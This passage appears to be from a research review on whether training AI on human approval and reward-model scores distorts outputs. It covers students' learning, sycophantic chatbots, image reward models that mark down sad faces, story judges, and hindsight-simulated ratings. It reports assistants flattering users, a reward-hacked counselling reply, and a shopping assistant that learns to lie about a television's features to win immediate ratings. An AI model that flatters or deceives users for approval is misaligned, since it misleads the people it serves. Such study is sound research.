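| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
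| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Giving up explains only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the problems they attempted (0.57/0.80), compared with 83% for the others (0.74/0.89).

The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect on fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants who couldn't do fractions could still qualify by copying the assistant's answers. In the second, they therefore added a test before the assistant appeared. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

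How well people did later seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. All these groups started with similar scores. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as proof that hints are harmless.

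The participants may also not have wanted to get better at fractions. Someone who is tripling a recipe wants to know how much flour to use, and an assistant that made her work it out would be annoying. With no money at stake, skipping a tedious problem was sensible. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people right away, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. They show that help can harm people in ways they don't notice at the time, but because they didn't measure approval, they don't show that people would rate the more helpful assistant higher.

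An earlier experiment addresses that question more directly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their notes and textbooks, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. They didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm, but students who used it wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others. Students therefore judged both versions too favourably.

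### When the chatbot disagrees

Advice about one's own life can be difficult in a different way, because the hard part is hearing something unwelcome. Hall and Hart (2026) studied this in *Does AI encourage lax thinking ...?*, published in Computers in Human Behavior. According to Jason Lee (2026) on the Korean site Prism Agenda, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

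People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one.

The physics students had enjoyed the active class less and felt they learned less from it. Hall and Hart's participants seem to have recognised that the challenge taught them something, but they still preferred the other chatbot. A developer who asked them "Did you learn anything?" would have collected quite different data from one who asked "Would you use this again?" But the participants' feeling that they had learned doesn't show that they had. As Lee points out, nobody checked whether the challenged participants later made better decisions, and each had only one conversation on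 one kind of topic.

People still tend to prefer agreement when they can compare. In the last study of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

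Nearly half of them, though, picked something other than the flatterer. A low rating for a challenging chatbot can also be fair. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, some participants felt guilty and uncomfortable instead of reflecting on what they had done. Others called the chatbot "snarky" or "rude", or didn't take it seriously. One said, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new". That participant was apparently open to the advice but objected to the tone. A developer who assumed that every complaint about a challenge came from someone avoiding the truth would never train the assistant to be tactful.

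### Serious films for another night

People may want difficult art in general but not want it tonight. In *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked people to choose from 24 films, some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some serious, such as *Schindler's List*. 66% chose a light film for the same night, compared with 37% for the next viewing date and 29% for the one after that.

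In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, using four months of records from an online service that posted DVDs to its customers. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. When someone rented a documentary first and an action film second, the chance that the action film went back first rose slightly, by about 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of 12%.

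One explanation is that people, on reflection, want to see serious films, but each evening a stronger impulse leads them to watch something else. A user might likewise set an assistant to "challenge my thinking" on Monday and reward it for agreeing with her on Thursday. But the Monday choice could be the mistaken one. Someone who orders a three-hour documentary may wrongly expect to be less tired and more cultured by the time she watches it. Milkman and colleagues found that the difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service, which suggests that people learn something about their own habits.

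Neither study shows which choice was better. To find out, researchers would have needed to assign films at random and ask people some weeks later which they were glad to have seen. Even then, they would be comparing two opinions, with no measure like the physics test for deciding between them.

### Poems that readers rate too highly, or don't

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery used poems by ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They had ChatGPT 3.5, a far weaker model than today's, imitate each poet, and they used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. In the first experiment, 1,634 participants tried to tell which poems people had written. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

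In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems for overall quality and for features such as rhythm, beauty and how moving they were. Some were told that a person had written the poem, some that an AI had, and some were told nothing about the author. People gave lower ratings when they believed the author was an AI. But all three groups tended to rate the AI's poems higher than the famous poets'.

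Most of these readers seldom read poetry. Porter and Machery think the readers preferred the AI's poems because they could understand them. A poem by T. S. Eliot takes more than one reading to understand, and some participants apparently mistook its obscurity for a machine's incoherence. If that's right, they made the same kind of error as students who take effort as a sign of poor learning.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that the imitations are bad poems. He thinks the experiment measured what inexperienced readers could notice, and that its results give no reason to think the machine wrote better than Plath. But a reader who enjoyed one of the imitations could fairly ask what their mistake was.

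Experts can judge writing differently from other readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared short prose passages by trained writers and by AI models, all imitating well-known authors. The readers were 28 experts with graduate training in writing and 131 other people, none of whom knew who had written which passage. When the AI models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for its quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. The other readers had no such clear preference.

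The researchers then trained a model on each author's complete works, and the experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds of nearly two to one on quality. This makes it hard to dismiss their earlier verdict as prejudice against machines, and it also means that experts won't always prefer human writing. In the first round, the experts disliked something about the writing itself that other readers either missed or didn't mind.

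Ratings of the same picture depend just as much on who is looking and what they believe. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, and liked the AI images more. *Humans versus AI* describes an experiment in which people saw two abstract paintings, both by human artists, and tended to prefer whichever one was labeled "human-created". It also cites an experiment in which people thought better of machine-made art after watching a video of a robot physically producing it, perhaps because they take visible effort as a sign of quality.

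### Whether expert readers are right

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume argued that the best guide to a work's quality is the shared verdict of good critics, who have sharp perception, long practice, wide experience of other works and freedom from prejudice. To show that such people detect something real, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

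The physics students said the lecture had taught them more, and the exam showed that it hadn't. There is no such test for a poem. Experts can point to a rhyme that forces the wrong word or an image that thousands of earlier poems have used, and an inexperienced reader may come to see it too. But if she sees it and still likes the poem, no further fact shows that she is mistaken.

Experts' agreement could also partly reflect their training, since people with graduate degrees in writing have spent years learning to admire the same books. Ordinary literary education doesn't guarantee good judgement by the experts' own standards either. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving Cambridge students poems without the authors' names. The students had a week to comment, far longer than people spend on an online survey, but they still misread or dismissed several poems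 by famous writers.

In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised a harder question for Hume's view: even if the critics are right about which works are best, why should someone who is happy with simpler ones care? He answered that people who can appreciate the greatest works can also compare them with easier ones, so their preference is evidence that others would find the great works more rewarding too, if they learned how to read them. This gives the inexperienced reader a reason to be curious about Eliot. The strength of that reason depends on how long learning would take her, whether she would ever enjoy his work as the critics do, and what else she could do with the time. After a year of reading modernist poetry, she might still prefer the songs she liked before.

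One experiment came close to testing how people's ratings of art change over time. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, showed students slides of paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American artist whose pictures of glowing cottages sold in huge numbers but whom critics despised. The more often the students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Repeated viewing did not make them like paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais less. Perhaps people notice flaws in a weak picture only after several looks, and the same could happen with an AI's imitation of Whitman.

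In a similar test for poems, people would read the same few every week for a couple of months and rate them each time. If ratings of the imitations fell and ratings of the originals rose, a single early rating would be a poor guide for anyone choosing a poem to reread. It could still be a good guide for someone choosing a verse for a birthday card that a friend will read once.

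## Whether reward models and user ratings mark down sadness and unwelcome answers

A researcher can test a reward model in an afternoon by giving it two pictures or two replies that differ in one respect and seeing which scores higher, whereas learning whether readers have changed their minds about a poem may take months. The clearest results so far come from tests with pictures, which are also the least like the bereaved woman's case.

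### Sad faces

An image reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a score. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models score an unhappy face above a happy one when the prompt describes an unhappy face. They generated pictures of happy people, then used an image editor to make the faces sad, angry or fearful while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Each model scored the pictures against a prompt describing the negative emotion, and was right if it scored the matching picture higher.

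| Model | Angry faces | Fearful faces | Sad faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3, which learned from people's choices between images, did worse than a coin toss on all three emotions. BLIP, which only learned to match pictures with text, nearly always recognised anger and sadness, so the expressions weren't too subtle. HPSv2 and ImageReward also learned from human preferences, and both did worse than BLIP on every emotion. But HPSv2 was right about 88% of the sad faces, so a model can learn from preferences without becoming strongly biased against sadness.

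In the experiment, the happy picture was always the original and the unhappy one was always an edited copy. If the editing left small flaws, HPSv3 may have been penalising those as well as the unhappiness. Researchers could check by starting with sad faces and editing them into happy ones.

Developers use these scores to train image generators, so Guo and colleagues also looked at what generators draw. They wrote 30 prompts whose only emotional word was "happy" or a word for sadness, fear or anger. They used BLIP to rate how well each face showed the emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator called Flux Dev scored about 0.5 on all four emotions. DanceFlux, a version of Flux trained further on the scores of an aesthetic reward model, scored higher than Flux Dev on happiness (0.61) but lower on sadness (0.36), fear (0.33) and anger (0.27). When prompted for a negative emotion, DanceFlux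 usually drew a neutral or even a cheerful face.

This is good evidence that training on approval can change what people receive, at least for pictures. Oddly, DanceFlux was trained with HPSv2.1, a reward model closely related to the one that did fairly well with sad faces. Perhaps a cheerful face raises the score slightly for almost any prompt, and training adds up thousands of these small advantages. If so, a developer who tested only the reward model could miss the problem.

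Other generators did not have this problem. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it on their own team's taste instead of a general standard, scored 0.55 on sadness, and Google's Nano Banana scored 0.70, higher than its score for happiness. An earlier study that Guo and colleagues cite found that image generators tended towards negative emotions. The bias depends on whose preferences a developer uses and how heavily it relies on them.

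### *The Scream* and other paintings

Guo and colleagues found a similar bias against deliberately ugly pictures. They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI model rewrite them to ask for things like poor lighting, blur or gloom. HPSv3 correctly scored a picture that followed the new prompt above one that followed the original caption only 38% of the time, compared with 97% for BLIP. They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or strange exposure, and generated a clean picture of each subject. Even when the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

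HPSv3 gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, while attractive AI pictures often get between 10 and 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, only 0.63 points below the average painting. Most of the gap between *The Scream* and a typical AI picture therefore seems to have little to do with anguish, because HPSv3 gives low scores to paintings in general.

A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, either. HPSv3 predicts which picture most people would choose, and most people wouldn't choose *The Scream* for a kitchen calendar. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow average tastes by default, but they object when it overrides a user who has asked for something else. A user who asks for a sad picture and gets a smiling one hasn't received what she asked for, whichever theory of well-being is right.

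HPSv3's developers also removed much of the disagreement from their data before training. They accepted only annotators whose choices matched those of professional artists at least 80% of the time, and kept only image pairs for which their confidence that annotators agreed was at least 95%. Almost nine in ten annotators were between 18 and 40. Someone who consistently preferred bleak pictures would have had little influence on the scores.

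### Gloomy words

Text reward models seem more likely than HPSv3 to accept something negative when a user asks for it. Christian and colleagues asked ten of them "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, at least 128,000 per model, as an answer. They compared the scores with two lists of words that experts had rated for emotional tone.

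Positive words scored higher, as expected given the question. But in eight of the ten models, the difference between a pleasant word and a wonderful one changed the score more than the difference between an unpleasant word and a terrible one.

When the researchers then asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the models also distinguished more sharply among negative words than among positive ones, though only five of the ten models showed this pattern individually. A simple penalty on gloomy words can't explain this reversal. Christian and colleagues suspect that the usual instruction to raters also has an effect. Raters are asked which reply is better, never which is worse, and this may leave reward models poor at telling bad replies apart.

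The test used requests for the best or worst of something, whereas the bereaved woman described dialling her mother's number. It therefore doesn't show how a reward model would score a sad reply that suits her message but that she hasn't requested. The test's one-word answers also leave out nearly everything that makes a condolence kind or clumsy.

The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, partly because cheerful words are common. Once the researchers allowed for that, the pattern held in only two models for the "best" question but in eight for the "worst". If the same were true of whole replies about sad subjects, a stock phrase of sympathy could score higher than an unusual remark about her Sunday calls.

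### Stories that give away their endings

The preferences of AI judges matter too. EQ-Bench is a popular test of creative writing in which an AI judge marks stories against 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this judge scored stories by leading AI models above short stories from *The New Yorker*. They think the judge overlooked tension, which isn't among the 22 criteria.

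To measure tension, they stop a story after a sentence and have one AI model write 100 possible endings based only on the text so far. A second model compares these with what actually happens. If 85 of the 100 are wrong, the story scores 0.85 at that point. They repeat this after every sentence, from a tenth of the way through almost to the end, and take the average:

tension = average over sentences of (wrong endings / 100)

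| Source of stories | AI judge's score (out of 100) | Wrong endings, whole story | Wrong endings, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateurs, selected stories | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateurs, unselected stories | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading AI models | 81.9 | 63.0% | 21.5% |

In the last fifth of a story, the predictions were right almost four times out of five for AI stories but still less than half the time for stories from *The New Yorker*.

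To check the measure, five expert readers rated the tension in six stories. They agreed with it about which of two stories was tenser in 11 of the 15 possible pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was very small and used only AI-generated stories. The model that compared endings agreed with most human readers 68% of the time, nearly as often as two human readers agreed with each other (70.5%).

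The AI judge doesn't seem to penalise tension. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan what to withhold from the reader before writing each story. Wrong endings rose from 61% to 75%, and the judge's score rose from 82 to 85. With two other models the score fell slightly, but none of these changes was larger than chance could explain. If the judge penalised tension, the planned stories should have scored lower. An assistant trained on this judge's scores might still write stories with less tension, but only because tension wouldn't raise its score.

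Tension is also different from sadness. Audiences cry at *Romeo and Juliet* even though the prologue announces that the lovers will die. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a story can be hard to predict because it makes no sense. They also assume that *The New Yorker*'s fiction is better, and a reader who likes a tidy ending might disagree.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the preferred story from a set of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Existing reward models were right between 15% and 50% of the time, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, reached 66%. Existing models did noticeably worse when a person had written the preferred story and AI had written the others. The answers are open to question, however, because for most sets four AI models voted on the best story and people then checked the result. Xia and colleagues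 also trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it reached 75%, so different data can evidently make reward models much better at judging fiction.

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries of recent films with plots that GPT-4 wrote from the same opening situations, and found fewer unhappy endings in GPT-4's plots. The hero's fortunes declined steadily in 14.6% of the films and 1.3% of GPT-4's plots. They fell, recovered and fell again at the end in 9.3% of the films and 1.7% of GPT-4's plots. Tian and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible cause, but they didn't compare GPT-4 with a version trained without it. The GPT-4 they tested is also several generations old, so the figures don't show what current models write.

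### When the user is wrong

Most of the research on conversation concerns sycophancy. Comforting a mourner can be sycophantic, as when a reply tells a daughter who neglected her mother that she did everything she could. Studies of sycophancy can show whether raters would mark down an honest reply to her.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets of human choices between replies. An AI grader rated how far each reply endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. They also separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't.

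| Collection | Who chose | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the message | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the preferred and rejected replies were most often equally validating. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when visitors to Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they clearly favoured replies that went along with it. In the same situation, annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured replies that did not go along with the claim.

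Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that visitors to a public site pick whatever they personally like, while the annotators may have thought more about values. Whatever the reason, the two groups were asked in different ways and gave different answers about the same kind of claim, so a developer can't attribute all the sycophancy in a dataset to human nature.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports a similar comparison for 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation. Raters apparently liked replies that acknowledged feelings, but had no particular preference for replies that left a mistaken assumption unchallenged. This is weak evidence that raters might not mark down the reply that focuses on the woman's loss, since it acknowledges her feelings at least as much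 as reassurance does.

However, ELEPHANT treats emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) criticises it for counting any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. By ELEPHANT's standard, both replies to the bereaved woman would look sycophantic. The *FIGS* researchers also wrote deliberately cold replies, which did well on ELEPHANT but mostly failed their own test of whether a reply validates feelings to a suitable degree. Training an assistant to avoid everything that ELEPHANT counts might therefore reduce flattery but make the assistant much worse at comforting people who are grieving.

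### Thumbs-up and regret

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting what users believed, valued or did. In such conversations, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting them, call a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message for the user to send unchanged.

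For all three kinds of risk, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than conversations in general. The rate was also above average when a user appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when a user appeared to have made a judgement or acted in a way that wasn't true to their own values. Those conversations often contained signs of regret. Some people had sent a message the assistant wrote and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

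These results suggest that ratings can reflect harm once users notice it. Someone who still believes a false theory has no reason to press thumbs-down and may even be grateful. The woman would be in a similar position if reassurance had harmed her without her noticing.

The ratings don't show that users liked these conversations because of the risk, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a breakup message and gets a good one has got what she asked for. Sharma and colleagues mention that people may have a lasting wish to let others decide for them, so a thumbs-up could reflect a considered desire. Each kind of severe risk was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

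The researchers then tested whether a preference model, another name for a reward model, would encourage such replies. They prepared 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit them and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, chose among these. If it favoured risky replies, their share among its choices should have risen as it was given more replies to choose from. The share hardly rose or fell.

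Users' ratings leaned towards risky conversations, while the preference model was roughly neutral. Because the two results come from different conversations, they can't show how much of the users' bias a preference model removes, but they do show that a bias in thumbs-up data needn't appear at full strength in the scores that train an assistant. Still, training on a neutral model's scores would leave an assistant as likely to give a risky reply as before.

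The most vulnerable users described crises such as bereavement, but the classifiers screened for distorted beliefs and choices, not for comfort offered too soon.

### Advice after a quarrel

Experiments can separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who receives it, which observational ratings can't do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot, randomly assigned to either endorse what they had done or disapprove of it. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply.

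| | Imagined quarrels, first experiment | Imagined quarrels, second experiment | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

People who got the endorsing reply rated its quality roughly 9 to 15% higher than people who got the disapproving reply rated theirs. They were also more inclined to return to the chatbot, by about 13% in the experiment with real quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the endorsing one.

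This evidence applies fairly directly to the daughter who did neglect her mother. She would probably give a higher rating to a reply that excused her, and might then be less likely to call the aunt she has also been neglecting. The evidence is much less relevant to a daughter with nothing to reproach herself for, because neither reassurance nor a question about her mother tells her that she was right or wrong.

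One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the tone, making half the replies warm and human-sounding and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how people rated the reply's quality or to their willingness to make up. People were apparently rewarding agreement rather than kindness. This weakens the excuse that an honest assistant has to be cold, though mourners may care more about tone than people reading about a stranger's quarrel.

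The imagined quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and other users had already judged that they had. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was at fault. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot may have been the one that misled its users. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. They measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships afterward.

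### Where the flattery comes from

Leading assistants flatter their users. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 of them endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Training on approval could be responsible, but so could other parts of training.

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. The model first learns to continue text, then imitates example conversations, and then learns from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, took three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage and ran three tests of sycophancy on them, including most of ELEPHANT's measures, for nine comparisons in all. Preference training raised sycophancy in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

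Scores on the ELEPHANT measures rose most when the models were trained to imitate example conversations. One model, Tülu 3, rose from 47.5% to 74.5% at that stage, then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Some of that rise may reflect warmth, given what ELEPHANT counts.

This is the best evidence here against the claim that training on approval changes what people receive. But it comes from small models, with three to eight billion parameters, which their developers trained directly on preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The big companies' preference data could have a stronger effect. The example conversations may also reflect approval, since whoever wrote or selected them presumably chose replies they expected people to like. Even so, if a developer changed only the ratings, an assistant trained like Tülu 3 might still flatter people almost as much as before.

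### A test with students and mourners

None of these experiments had a reward model choose between reassuring a mourner and talking with her about her loss, or between giving a student the answer and giving her a useful hint. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closest, with replies to people in counselling. In one example, a man remembers having delicious ice cream with his wife after her dentist's appointment. The model trained on a reward model alone replies "I love how you framed it" and asks what she was like on that first date, although he hasn't mentioned a first date. The reply is gushing and careless, but the memory is a happy one, so the example doesn't show whether the reward model marks down sadness.

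Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether reward models mark down worthwhile difficulty. They could take messages from students like those in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish experiment, have teachers write a full answer and a useful hint for each, and have a range of reward models score both. Some messages should say what the student wants, such as to finish tonight's homework or manage without help in Friday's exam. A reward model that scored the full answer higher even for the student with the exam would be marking down a difficulty she had asked for and would probably benefit from. The researchers should also include some useless hints, because a model that scored every hint highly would be no better.

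No exam can test whether a reply to a grieving person is good, so researchers could begin with what mourners ask for. Bereaved volunteers would help write 400 messages like the one about the Sunday call. Each message would have three versions: one asking for reassurance, one asking to talk about the person who died, and one asking for neither. Counsellors would write two equally long, warm and well-written replies, one that reassures and one that keeps the focus on the loss, plus a clumsy version of each.

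*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) offers a model for the scoring. Its researchers had five reward models and an AI judge score five ways of responding to the same queries, some of them refusals. Because reward models use different scales, they converted each score into a number of standard deviations above or below that model's own average:

standardised score = (score − model's average)/(model's standard deviation)

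The messages that contain a request would work like the test with sad faces. A good reward model would score reassurance higher when the mourner asks for it and the other reply higher when she asks to talk. A model that scored reassurance higher in both cases would have a bias like HPSv3's. With 400 messages, the share of correct choices would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The clumsy replies would test whether a model can tell a good reply from a bad one of the same kind, because its other choices would mean little if it couldn't.

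For the messages that ask for neither, the researchers would need to know what mourners choose. If 1,000 bereaved volunteers each judged 20 messages, every message would get 50 choices. Suppose a share q of them choose the reply that stays with the loss, B, over the reassuring one, A. A reward model that reproduced their choices would have a gap r_B − r_A equal to ln(q/(1 − q)), so any further penalty is

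extra penalty = ln(q/(1 − q)) − (r_B − r_A)

This calculation needs the original scores rather than standardised ones, and it works only for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 40% of volunteers choose B, which gives log-odds of −0.41, but the reward model scores B 1.5 points below A. The extra penalty is the difference, about 1.1. The model's scores imply that only 18% of mourners would choose B, so it would penalise B much more than mourners do. If the extra penalty were zero, the reward model would match mourners' choices, and anyone who still thought the assistant reassured people too much would have to argue that the mourners were choosing badly.

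The researchers should then train an assistant on the reward model and compare its replies to the same messages before and after. DanceFlux shows why this step is needed, because a close relative of its reward model had looked fairly harmless when scoring pairs of faces. Yang and colleagues' results show the opposite could also happen, with preference training making little difference.

The volunteers would choose right after reading the two replies. If people in mourning tend to misjudge what will help them, a reward model that made the same mistake would score as perfectly accurate on the test.

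## Whether later judgement is a better target than immediate approval

If people in mourning misjudge what will help them, a developer could ask them again later. By Sunday the bereaved woman will know how she slept and whether she wishes she had talked about her mother. A hindsight judgement, which a person makes after seeing what followed from an output, can take these things into account, unlike a thumbs-up given on the night.

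### Revealing the outcome before the rating

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and people have to live with bad advice before anyone learns from it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcomes instead. In its main example, a shopping assistant helps a customer who needs an 8K screen choose among three televisions. The assistant can see a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them.

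In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant as soon as the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds two steps before the rating. First, a language model playing the customer decides what to buy, if anything. Second, the simulated customer learns whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The simulated customer then says which of two conversations was better, and training continues as usual.

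Liang and colleagues defined a "true utility" to measure how well customers really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

Suppose none of the televisions has an 8K screen, but the assistant says that one does. A customer who is 90% sure that this is true, and thinks it's the best buy, expects a score of

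0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest assistant would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a score of 0. The lie scores higher than that if the customer rates it immediately, but scores −1 once the customer learns what the television can do.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly gave the television an 8K screen 20% of the time, the lie would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than honesty. The assistant can make the customer 90% sure that the screen is 8K, but it can't affect how often the simulator makes that mistake.

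Liang and colleagues trained small open models on either immediate ratings or ratings made with hindsight. The simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate ratings, but their true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the ratings were made with hindsight. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the trained assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
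|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so a developer comparing their immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a general test of trustworthiness, the hindsight-trained model made things up less often than the model it started from. Its sycophancy score barely improved, though, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

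### From televisions to grief

In the shopping task, the customer's need is fixed before the conversation starts, and a table shows whether the purchase meets it. The immediate rating is misleading because the assistant lied. In the bereaved woman's case, no table lists what she needs, and neither reply has to tell her anything false. Asking her later helps only if she has learned something since that night, such as how she slept.

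A simulator would also be much less reliable here, because it would have to predict how a mourner will feel weeks after reading a message. If it had learned the popular idea that everyone must work through grief, which Bonanno's research contradicts, it might predict that reassured mourners suffer later. Training would then favour the harder reply.

RLHS would also lose its main protection, which is that the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome. The simulator can determine whether a television has an 8K screen without using the conversation, but it would need the text of a condolence to predict its effect. The assistant could then learn to write whatever makes the simulated mourner recover, whether or not it would help a real one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex situations that unfold over a long time.

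### Asking real users again

Researchers can also wait for real outcomes. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens. When the person later opens an email that seems to be about the same topic, such as a hotel booking, BITE prompts them for a second rating.

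Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about two days apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. Trust was the only one of the five qualities rated that showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because even if no quality had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

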